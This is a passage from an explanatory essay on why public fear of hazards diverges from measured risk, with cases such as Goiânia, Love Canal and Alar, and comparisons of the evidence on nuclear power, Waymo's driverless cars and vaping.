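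Su and colleagues (2009) questioned whether a switch from planes to cars caused the extra deaths. In *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, they found that the extra deaths were concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, and that more drivers there received citations involving alcohol or drugs. They argued that stress had made people drive worse. If so, the attacks still led to road deaths, but not because people misjudged the relative dangers of driving and flying.

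*9/11, Act II* (Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2012) compared states and found that the rise in traffic deaths varied across the country and that increases in miles driven best explained the pattern. Stress alone would have raised deaths mostly near New York, whether or not people drove more. Driving did increase somewhat more in states nearer New York, but it depended more on opportunity, measured by the amount of highway and the number of cars per inhabitant. This supports the original explanation that people drove instead of flying, though stress may still have contributed, and a comparison of states cannot show which drivers would otherwise have flown.

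Even so, people who drove instead of flying may have been acting reasonably for some weeks. In the autumn of 2001 nobody knew whether more hijackings would follow, and the safety record of earlier years was a poor guide to that. Their choice is harder to defend by the following summer, when, by Gigerenzer's estimate, the extra road deaths were still continuing.

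## How does a small hazard become a large public fear?

Most people have never seen a reactor accident or a plane crash. They learn about such dangers from journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, who can make them seem larger or smaller. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework for tracing that process. Its idea of amplification comes from communications theory, in which a transmitter strengthens some signals, weakens others and sends on an altered message.

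The process starts with an event, such as an accident, a leak or a worrying scientific report. News of it passes through "stations", which include scientists, government agencies, the news media, campaign groups and people's own friends. Each station takes in only some of the information, interprets it and passes on a new version. The interpretation often relies on shortcuts such as the availability heuristic. Kasperson and colleagues expect alarm to grow when coverage is heavy, when experts disagree in public, when the story is dramatic, and when it evokes strong images such as a mushroom cloud.

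This filtering can begin with the experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took action on EDB, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain, when the public was anxious about contaminated food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two sources, although it knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to EDB. So the public heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not from the air.

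People's responses then have their own effects, such as lost sales, protests and stricter regulation, and other people react to those effects. In one of the paper's examples, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French producers were at first pleased by their rivals' trouble, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than 25 per cent.

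Kasperson and colleagues suggest four influences on how people respond to news of a hazard. Mental shortcuts and personal values affect how serious a danger seems, and social groups may take it up in their political disputes. People also respond to an event's "signal value", or what they think it reveals about the future. A train crash may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families, because people think they understand trains, while a minor reactor accident may lead people to think that nobody is in control. An event can also leave a stigma, a bad reputation that makes people avoid a place or product.

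The response can also change the physical danger. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

### The Goiânia accident

In September 1987 two scrap collectors in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people, took apart a radiotherapy machine that a clinic had left in its old building. The machine contained caesium-137, a radioactive material that glowed blue in the dark. A junkyard owner bought the remains and gave grains of the material to friends and relatives, and some people rubbed them on their skin. About two weeks passed before anyone identified the cause of the illnesses that followed.

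The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported in *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) that four people died and that monitoring teams found contamination in or on 249 people. Beyond Nuclear International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, reports in *The blue powder entranced. Then it killed* (2018) that state prosecutors and a victims' association dispute the official toll and put the number of people affected at 1,400 or more.

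The news reached a public that remembered the Chernobyl disaster of the previous year. The IAEA describes the early coverage as sensational and often wrong, and later coverage as much more responsible. About 112,000 people were monitored for radiation, and 74 per cent of them had come forward unprompted because they were afraid. *The Reality of Perception* (Petterson, 1988), an anthropologist's account based on two visits to Brazil, puts the number at 125,000 and says that officials had tried to discourage people from coming.

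Of the first 60,000 people checked, about 5,000 had symptoms such as rashes, vomiting or diarrhoea, and none of them was contaminated. Petterson attributes the symptoms to stress or allergies. But people who already had a rash had more reason than others to get checked, so the figure does not measure how many people became ill from fear.

The secondary effects reached beyond the city. According to Petterson, the wholesale value of the state's farm output fell by 50 per cent within two weeks, although the main crops grew outside Goiânia and nobody had found contamination in them. Prices of textiles and other manufactured goods fell by about 40 per cent, and one large hotel lost about 1,000 reservations. Hotels elsewhere turned away Goiânia residents, some pilots refused to fly with them, and people in São Paulo stoned cars with Goiânia number plates. More than 8,000 residents obtained certificates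 stating that they were not contaminated.

The IAEA reports a smaller fall, of about a quarter, in sales of the state's main products. The two sources may cover different periods. Petterson also relied on interviews with officials. State officials had a reason to emphasise the state's losses because it was in dispute with the federal government over who should pay for the accident.

Competing states then exaggerated the danger to push down the price of Goiás's goods, and Rio de Janeiro passed a law against burying nuclear waste within its borders. Under public and political pressure, the authorities set emergency response limits at roughly a tenth of the lowest levels at which international bodies recommended intervening. The clean-up produced 3,500 cubic metres of waste, or more than 275 lorry loads, and the IAEA attributes that volume to the strict limits.

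Some of the fear was reasonable. Getting checked made sense because monitoring found contamination in about 1 in 450 of the people checked, and for two weeks nobody had known where the powder was going. Refusing grain from distant farms was much less sensible. The framework treats both reactions as responses to the same signal and does not distinguish between them.

Evidence that fear alone can damage an economy was useful to some research funders. Nevada's Nuclear Waste Project Office helped fund the paper by Kasperson and colleagues while the state was opposing a federal plan to bury nuclear waste there. This funding is a reason to check the loss figures carefully, though the IAEA, which promotes nuclear energy, also reported large losses.

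### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how a fear can grow with little new evidence. When someone expresses a worry, it brings the danger to other people's minds and makes it seem more likely. They express the worry too, and it spreads further. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade and distinguish two reasons why people join one.

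In an informational cascade, people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. Suppose a waste dump is harmless, and each neighbour has private evidence that points to the truth two times in three. The neighbours give their opinions one after another. There is a 1 in 9 chance that the evidence misleads both of the first two, who then say the dump is dangerous. A third neighbour whose own evidence suggests it is safe will sensibly go along with them, because two opinions outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so the whole street ends up with a false belief based on two people's evidence. This is a simple version of the economic models that Kuran and Sunstein draw on. It depends on the neighbours sharing only their conclusions, since they would probably notice the mistake if they compared their evidence.

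In a reputational cascade, people profess a belief because they would lose approval by disagreeing. Kuran and Sunstein think this happened among US officials after TWA flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Nothing in the wreckage pointed to a bomb or missile, but denying terrorism would have seemed callous, and the government soon adopted security measures expected to cost taxpayers $400 million a year. Their article offers little direct evidence of what those officials privately believed. People who believe a claim and people who pretend to believe it make the same public statements, so a reputational cascade is hard to distinguish from one driven by sincere belief.

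Good evidence can end an informational cascade, because people joined it to learn the truth. It may do little against a reputational cascade, in which many people already doubt the danger but are waiting for somebody respected to say so first.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". These include environmental campaigners who publicise disasters and companies that publicise huge damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. A cascade can also do good by drawing attention to a real but neglected problem.

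### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's main example of a harmful cascade is Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York. By 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company had dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an old canal there. It covered the waste with soil and sold the land to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were then built in the area. In 1976 the canal overflowed after years of heavy rain, and local newspapers reported stories of burnt children and black sludge.

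Lois Gibbs, a resident who read the reports in 1978, went door to door and organised the homeowners. That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and proposed moving pregnant women and children under two. This alarmed the residents who would stay behind, and Gibbs asked what the dump would do to them. The governor, who was seeking re-election, soon agreed to move 239 families.

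In May 1980 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a leaked study had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Other scientists later discredited the study. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste dumps, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work. Kuran and Sunstein argue that nobody has shown that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone.

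Later research gives their view some support. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) followed 5,052 people and found 304 cancers between 1979 and 1996, 0.95 times the number expected from rates in the rest of the state outside New York City. Bladder and kidney cancers were more than 40 per cent above the expected number, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. An earlier paper from the same project, *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008), found no difference in overall death rates.

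The evidence on births is less reassuring. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* found a significantly higher risk of preterm birth among children born there before the evacuation. It also reports that tests of residents' stored blood detected three of eight chemicals in most samples, and that levels of two of them were higher in people who had lived closest to the canal. Earlier studies had found larger harms. In one, reported by the environmental newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, 12.1 per cent of homeowners' babies had serious birth defects, against 6.2 per cent in a comparison group. But the later paper criticises early studies of birth defects for relying on volunteers and on their own reports.

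The cancer results cannot settle whether the evacuation was necessary, because it ended most people's exposure. They show what happened to people who left, and those who stayed might have fared worse. *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* (Clapp, 2009), by an epidemiologist, adds that nobody measured exposure before 1978 and that many residents were still fairly young when the follow-up ended.

The cascade account explains well how the alarm spread, but the alarm could still have had some basis, since true beliefs can spread in the same way. Kuran and Sunstein say that a reader who rejects one of their examples need not reject the theory. That is fair for their explanation of how fears spread, but their claim that cascades can produce wasteful laws depends on the examples, and it becomes weaker if some of the fears were partly justified.

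### Alar

Growers sprayed the chemical Alar on apples to keep them on the tree longer. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, estimated that it would give cancer to about one exposed preschool child in 4,200. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported this to some 40 million viewers, with a skull and crossbones over a picture of an apple. The NRDC had planned for many outlets to carry the message within a short time. Shops and schools removed apples, and Washington State's apple industry lost at least $125 million in six months. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000.

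Negin's 1996 magazine article, *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real*, replied that the warning was mostly right. Alar breaks down into UDMH, which the EPA classed as a probable human carcinogen. In late 1989 the agency decided to ban Alar because of the risk from long-term exposure. Negin accepts that viewers mistook a slow, cumulative risk for an immediate one. NRDC's *All About Alar* adds that the EPA had proposed a ban in 1984 but backed down, and that by 1986 the baby-food company Gerber had stopped accepting produce treated with Alar.

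Elizabeth Whelan, president of the American Council on Science and Health, wrote in to call the affair a hoax and object that the EPA's classification relied on tests that gave rodents high doses. Negin answered that the agency required evidence from two species and both sexes, and that Uniroyal, which made Alar, helped fund the council.

Much of this dispute mixes up hazard and risk. UDMH can be a probable carcinogen even if a child's chance of getting cancer from it is one in 250,000, the EPA's final estimate. The NRDC's figures imply that 20 to 26 million children were exposed, so the EPA's estimate would mean about 80 to 100 cancers, compared with the 4,700 to 6,200 that the NRDC predicted. A regulator could reasonably ban a chemical with few benefits to prevent 80 cancers, even if the risk from one apple is small enough for a parent to ignore.

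The industry's side also had availability entrepreneurs. Negin searched news coverage from 1995 and 1996 and found about 80 pieces that commented on whether Alar had been dangerous. All but a handful treated the scare as a false alarm. The American Council on Science and Health later congratulated itself for helping to spread that view. "The Alar scare" also became an easily remembered example that people could cite whenever somebody raised a worry about food.

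### Losing and regaining trust

People who cannot check a danger for themselves have to rely on those who manage it. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that conflicts over risk come more from distrust than from public ignorance, and that modern societies tend to destroy trust.

One survey, whose data Slovic later released as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998), asked people how 45 invented news events about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in the plant's managers. Respondents judged each event as if it were the only news and said how much it would raise or lower their trust. Slovic concluded that bad news lowers trust more than good news raises it.

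This asymmetry can be reasonable. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a plant's managers are honest. If honest managers have a 1 per cent chance of covering up a leak and dishonest ones have a 50 per cent chance, a single cover-up should reduce the neighbour's confidence to about 15 per cent. Good news is weaker evidence, because dishonest managers often avoid accidents too. If the chance of an accident-free year is 90 per cent under honest managers and 70 per cent under dishonest ones, it would take 16 such years in a row to restore the original confidence.

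Later work only partly supported Slovic's principle. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) tested it in two surveys about the nuclear power industry and the food supply. Whether the news was good or bad mattered, but so did how much people already trusted the industry. A trusted industry may therefore lose less trust after bad news than the principle suggests.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that distrust increases perceived risk. *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993) describes three experiments with invented news stories about how a government agency treated worried citizens. In the first two, readers rated the risk as higher after stories about public meetings full of distrust and controversy. Residents of Goiânia judged whether their homes were really clean by whether the technicians would accept water or coffee there.

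### Group identity

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that a group's choice of which dangers to fear supports its way of life. People who distrust big business may readily believe that an industrial chemical is dangerous, because the danger is a reason to control industry, while people who value free enterprise have a motive to doubt it. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues developed this into cultural cognition, a psychological theory that people tend to accept evidence about risk when it fits their group's values.

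*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) used the theory to criticise Sunstein's proposals to give experts more influence over regulation. If fears partly express people's values, an expert who compares only costs and benefits may be settling a political question without saying so. The paper concedes that this might have the advantage of keeping a divisive argument about values out of the law.

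Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, gives a rival explanation. Groups and nations fear different things because different examples come to mind. These fears then spread through cascades and group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme when they talk to each other. Researchers could compare the theories by giving opposing groups the same balanced information. The groups' views should move closer together if they disagreed only because they had heard different things, but may move further apart if identity influences which information they accept. Even then, people who disagree about whether a regulator is honest could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same report.

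### What the framework can predict

Some claims in the social amplification framework are testable. For example, it predicts that a small accident in an unfamiliar technology will cause more alarm than a larger one in a familiar technology. Other claims fit almost any outcome. Kasperson and colleagues say that direct experience of a hazard can increase or reduce concern, but they do not say which to expect in a given case. They called their work a framework, not yet a theory, and left open whether it would ever predict specific public reactions.

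They also deny that there is any "true" risk for society to distort. That makes amplification hard to measure, because the word implies a starting level. In practice they use technical experts' estimates as that level, so any error in those estimates becomes an error in the measured amplification.

*Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026) tried to measure part of the process by analysing headlines about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh. The share that emphasised the danger rose from 44 per cent in March to 84 per cent in June, although cases peaked in the second week of May. Reassuring headlines rose to 22 per cent in April, when a vaccination campaign began, and fell to 3 per cent by June. Negative coverage followed cumulative deaths rather than new cases. Journalists may respond to the accumulated toll, but a running total never falls, so it will match anything else that rises steadily.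 The study did not measure how frightened readers were.

People on social media can see how many others share a worry, which should make cascades easier to start. *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) applies the framework to a change in the terms of service of the social network X. Privacy complaints in particular communities grew into a platform-wide crisis, and the study counts X itself among the stations that amplified them. *Dynamics of Collective Information Processing for Risk Encoding in Social Networks* (2024) uses the timing, location and replies of tweets to map how people communicate in a crisis. With such records, researchers can follow a message from person to person, which was almost impossible in 1988. The records do not show whether the people who passed a message on believed it, so researchers cannot easily tell informational cascades from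 reputational ones.

### Large hazards that cause little concern

The same process can reduce public concern, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples include radon gas in homes, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, which are highly carcinogenic substances found in peanut butter. They think that some attenuation is necessary, because nobody could cope with worrying about every danger, but that it can also leave people unprotected.

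Kuran and Sunstein write that poor diet and lack of exercise received almost no attention as national problems while concern about Love Canal soared. They attribute 300,000 American deaths a year to these causes and 400,000 to tobacco. The government ran modest campaigns against smoking while generously subsidising tobacco farmers. Deaths like these happen one at a time and from familiar causes, so newspapers rarely have a single event to report, or campaigners one to publicise.

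Familiarity may also explain why Germans feared mad cow disease more than the British did. When it appeared in a handful of German cattle in 2000, 85 per cent of people polled in Germany called it a serious threat to public health, compared with 40 per cent in Britain, where it had killed more than 100 people. *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, in Nieman Reports, attributes the difference to the British having lived with the disease for 14 years. But by then the British government had also introduced controls on cattle feed and beef, so people there had some reason to think the worst was over, while Germans had just learned that the disease had reached them.

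## How wide is the gap for nuclear power, driverless cars and vaping?

Explanations of exaggerated fear are easiest to test where someone has measured both the harm and the public's opinion of it. Nuclear power has decades of accident records. Driverless cars have crash reports covering a few hundred million miles, but nearly all of that data is useful for assessing only one company. Vaping is the hardest of the three to test, because its most serious harms might take decades to appear and experts have had to estimate them.

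### Nuclear power

*Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026), a chart by the British non-profit statistics publisher Our World in Data, compares sources of electricity by deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly the amount 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. The fossil fuel rates come from a 2007 paper by Markandya and Wilkinson and mostly reflect deaths from air pollution. The wind and solar rates come from a database of accidents.

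| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Coal kills more than 800 times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. The differences in death rate between nuclear, wind and solar are too small to mean much. Most of hydropower's death rate comes from the 1975 collapse of China's Banqiao dam, which killed about 171,000 people.

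Our World in Data calculated the death rate for nuclear power itself by adding 433 deaths from Chernobyl to 2,314 from Fukushima and dividing the total by the roughly 97,000 terawatt-hours that the world's reactors produced between 1965 and 2021. Both death tolls are disputed.

The Chernobyl explosion in 1986 killed two workers, and radiation sickness killed 28 more people within months. Another 19 people who had survived radiation sickness died by 2004, though not all from radiation. The other 384 or so of the 433 deaths are an estimate for thyroid cancer. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, attributed to the accident about a quarter of the roughly 19,000 thyroid cancers among people who were children or teenagers when it happened. The estimate assumes that 8 per cent of the patients in that quarter die of the disease.

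Higher estimates include cancers among the millions of people who received small doses. They are based on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Suppose a dose of one sievert raises a person's chance of dying from cancer by 5 percentage points. If a million people each receive a hundredth of a sievert, about four years' worth of natural background radiation, then 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 500 extra deaths would be expected. About 200,000 of the same people will die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the extra 500. UNSCEAR considers such projections too uncertain to make.

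In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies that included the IAEA, projected that the Chernobyl accident would cause up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. The WHO later raised this to about 9,000 by including less contaminated areas. Researchers at its cancer agency projected about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, and a report for a Green member of the European Parliament projected 30,000 to 60,000. The IAEA promotes nuclear energy and the Greens oppose it, so neither the lowest nor the highest projection comes from a neutral party.

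The dispute over Chernobyl's death toll affects whether nuclear power is as safe as wind, but not whether it is safer than coal. A toll of 4,000 would give nuclear power a rate of 0.07 deaths per terawatt-hour, and a toll of 60,000 would give 0.64, less than a quarter of the rate for gas. A book by Alexey Yablokov and colleagues put the toll at 985,000, which most radiation scientists reject. Even that toll would give a rate of about 10, worse than gas but less than half the rate for coal.

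The comparison may still make nuclear power look slightly safer relative to coal than it is. The coal figure includes deaths that researchers inferred from small exposures to polluted air, which can't be identified individually any more than deaths from small radiation doses can. A consistent comparison would count deaths from small exposures for both fuels or for neither.

### Deaths from the Fukushima evacuation

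Nobody died of radiation sickness after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Japan's government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation. UNSCEAR does not expect a detectable rise in cancer among residents. The WHO estimated in 2013 that girls exposed as infants in the worst-affected place would have a 70 per cent higher lifetime risk of thyroid cancer, a rise from 0.75 to 1.25 per cent. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of Stanford projected 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range of 15 to 1,100.

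Almost all of the 2,314 deaths in Our World in Data's calculation are "disaster-related deaths" that officials certified in Fukushima prefecture, from causes such as exhaustion, interrupted medical care and suicide. More than 150,000 people left their homes. About nine in ten of the dead were 66 or older. More than 50 hospital and nursing-home patients died during hurried transfers or soon afterwards. Some of the people in the count might have died even without a nuclear accident, because the earthquake and tsunami had also forced people from their homes.

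The response to the accident therefore seems to have killed many more people than the radiation will. That does not make the whole evacuation a mistake. It reduced people's doses, which is partly why the projected cancer toll is low, and in the first days nobody knew how much radiation would escape. Moving frail patients without medical support is much harder to defend, as is keeping people away for years from places with low doses.

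These deaths also complicate the comparison between fear and measured risk. Without them, the nuclear rate would be about 0.004 deaths per terawatt-hour instead of 0.03, so more than four-fifths of the measured risk is harm from the response to accidents, and some of that harm came from fear. Counting these deaths makes sense if evacuations will always follow reactor accidents, but it also means that an official who calms the public could lower the measured risk without changing anything at a reactor.

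### Opinion on nuclear power

Americans have become more favourable to nuclear power. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* found that 61 per cent supported using it in March 2025, up from 55 per cent in 2023 and one point below the 2010 record. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 46 per cent wanted the country to put more emphasis on it, up from 32 per cent in 2019 and the highest share so far.

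Poll results on nuclear power depend heavily on the question asked. Bisconti Research (2026), a firm that has long polled for the nuclear industry, found that 87 per cent of Americans think nuclear energy will be important in meeting the country's electricity needs. But only 45 per cent told Gallup they would favour a plant in their area, and 53 per cent were opposed. In 2001, 34 per cent were in favour and 63 per cent were opposed.

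These questions measure opposition rather than perceived risk, since respondents weren't asked how many people nuclear power kills. Some of the local opposition probably has little to do with radiation, as Gallup found that 48 per cent of Americans strongly oppose an AI data centre in their area, compared with 34 per cent for a nuclear plant. The survey by Fox-Glassman and Weber is better evidence of a gap, because people scored nuclear power as riskier than motor vehicles. Road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, while Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American nuclear power station, caused no confirmed deaths.

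Dread explains this ranking well, since reactors combine a potential for catastrophe with a lack of personal control. It is less clear why some people dread reactors so much more than others. Among Gallup's 2026 respondents, 46 per cent of women strongly opposed a local plant, compared with 23 per cent of men, and Democrats were more often strongly opposed than Republicans. Education made almost no difference, with 35 per cent of graduates and 32 per cent of people with no college education strongly opposed. This counts against ignorance as the explanation, although a degree doesn't necessarily teach people about reactors.

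A change in how people see the benefits of nuclear power seems a better explanation for the recent rise in support than fading memories of Fukushima, which the availability heuristic would suggest. Support in Gallup's series was 57 per cent both just before the accident and a year after it, and it reached its low of 44 per cent only in 2016. Bisconti Research found that people who consider energy a serious problem are more favourable to nuclear power. They may feel better about the technology as a whole and so think it safer, as the affect heuristic predicts, or they may think it just as dangerous as before but now worth the risk. The polls can't distinguish these because they measure only support.

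### Driverless cars

The largest measurement of driverless cars' safety comes from Waymo, which runs most of them and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo compared human drivers with its robotaxis, which had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel up to June 2026. The robotaxis had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities, or 82 per cent fewer. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

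The size of the reduction depends on the human crash rate, which police reports understate because drivers don't report every crash. Waymo assumed that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, an estimate from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, and raised the human rate accordingly. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent. The correction is reasonable, and dropping it would not change the conclusion. Waymo made no such correction for serious injuries.

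Waymo also adjusted the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. But the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a careful, sober driver would gain less from switching. Waymo accepts that a benchmark of unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has independently checked Waymo's crash record. For IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and bumps that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police, which left 22 per cent of 736 crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. The human rate was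 4.06 per million, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). At 12,000 miles a year, the human rate works out to a crash about every 20 years, and Waymo's to one about every 65 years.

The IIHS study found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The results for individual cities were less consistent. Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes outside the serious category was in San Francisco, at 90 per cent, but IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes there. In Austin, where the sample was small, IIHS found 4 per cent more. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, so both may be right.

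Insurers profit when there are fewer crashes, but they have no obvious reason to flatter Waymo. IIHS does have some ties to the company. Waymo's page quotes IIHS's chief research officer, under the heading of research partners, praising Waymo's openness with data, and IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies must report their crashes but not their miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, and all the good news about driverless cars is about Waymo.

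Even Waymo has not driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths. Human drivers in the United States cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause about three over Waymo's distance. A difference between three deaths and one or two could easily be chance. Waymo's figures also cover only ordinary streets, because it has too few freeway miles to compare.

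### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The ban followed two kinds of incident, according to the Fortune report *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city.

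Waymo had already tried to fix the problem by recalling its fleet in June, after more than a dozen similar incidents (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It recalled the cars again in November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that this recall covered 4,488 vehicles and that there were eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in those incidents, and its only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways.

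The other November recall concerned cars that did not respond properly to police directing traffic by hand. Waymo had already updated the software. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that NHTSA is examining whether an earlier update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing lights. Most of these violations happened after that update. Federal investigators are also looking into a Waymo car that struck a child near a Santa Monica school in January.

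The ban may be reasonable even though the incidents hurt nobody and Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do. The 82 per cent figure does not cover freeways, so it doesn't show that the regulator was wrong. A car that drives at speed into a lane where people are working is a serious hazard, and eleven incidents without injury are weak evidence that the risk is small. Also, when one human driver misreads a row of cones, others may read it correctly, but every car in Waymo's fleet can make the same error. An incident without injuries can therefore reveal a good deal about future ones, which is what Kasperson and colleagues meant by signal value.

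### Who is afraid to ride

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 71 per cent said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, and 7 per cent said they would be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). In a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, six in ten drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13 per cent would trust one (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). The share who would trust one was 9 per cent a year earlier and, according to Kelley Blue Book, 15 per cent in 2022.

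So most Americans feel uneasy about a kind of car that, in the only fleet anyone can measure, causes about a fifth as many injury crashes as the cars they accept every day. The gap is hard to state more exactly, because comfort and crashes aren't measured in the same units. Pew also asked about driverless cars in general, not Waymo, and someone who pictures an unproven car from a company that publishes no mileage has good reason to hesitate.

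Lack of control does not fully explain the fear of driverless cars, because a passenger in an ordinary taxi has no control either. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that Americans became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways over those years, but less comfortable with robotaxis. The most common worry was a malfunction. Reports of strange mistakes by robotaxis may have made malfunctions easier to imagine, which would fit availability and social amplification. The trend alone doesn't show that the reports caused the change.

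Better understanding does not seem to be enough to remove the unease about driverless cars. The market research firm J.D. Power found that 58 per cent of Americans could correctly define full automation in 2026, up from 43 per cent two years earlier, but confidence barely changed (Pavlov, 2026, *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*).

Experience might do more to reduce fear. In the Pew survey, 40 per cent of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not. Because the survey was taken at a single time, it can't show whether riding made people more comfortable or whether people who were already comfortable were more likely to ride. Riders also made up only 5 per cent of the sample. To find out whether riding reduces fear, researchers would need to offer free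 rides to randomly chosen people and question them before and after.

Some of the unease about driverless cars is about jobs, which a low crash rate doesn't address. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found the British to be the most wary, with 73 per cent uneasy, and Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that their greatest fear is job losses. Londoners mostly feel uncomfortable too, yet they tend to believe that the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*.

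People may also expect more from a machine than from a human driver. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. That standard is hard to justify by counting injuries, since it would delay cars that already prevent them, but it is easier to justify if a company should answer for the risks it imposes on other people.

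### The risk of vaping

An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a mist that the user inhales. Nothing burns, so the user avoids the tar and carbon monoxide that do much of the damage in smoking. In 2015 Public Health England, then the government's health agency, estimated that vaping was around 95 per cent less harmful than smoking. The next year the Royal College of Physicians concluded that the long-term harm from vaping was unlikely to exceed 5 per cent of the harm from smoked tobacco.

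These figures are judgements rather than measurements. The 95 per cent figure came largely from a 2014 exercise in which 12 experts scored 12 nicotine products on 14 kinds of harm. Cigarettes scored 100 and e-cigarettes 4. An editorial in the medical journal *The Lancet* called the evidence flimsy and noted that some of the experts had links to the industry.

Better evidence has since come from chemical tests. Lion Shahab and colleagues reported in 2017 that long-term users who had switched completely to e-cigarettes had 97 per cent less of a marker for one tobacco carcinogen in their bodies than smokers did. But a fall in exposure may not bring an equal fall in disease. Smoking one cigarette a day carries around half the extra risk of heart disease that smoking 20 does, so even a small remaining exposure may matter a good deal for the heart.

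Nobody can yet count deaths from vaping directly. Lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, and e-cigarettes have been widely available only since about 2010. Most adults who vape used to smoke, so it is hard to tell which habit caused an illness. In 2018 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found conclusive evidence that switching completely from cigarettes to e-cigarettes reduces exposure to many toxic substances, but considered the long-term effects unclear.

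Smoking eventually kills about half of the people who never give it up. If vaping carries 5 per cent of that risk, it would kill roughly 2 or 3 in 100 long-term users. If experts have underestimated the risk by a factor of five, it would kill about 12 in 100. A smoker would be better off with either risk, but even 2 in 100 is a large risk for a teenager who would never have smoked.

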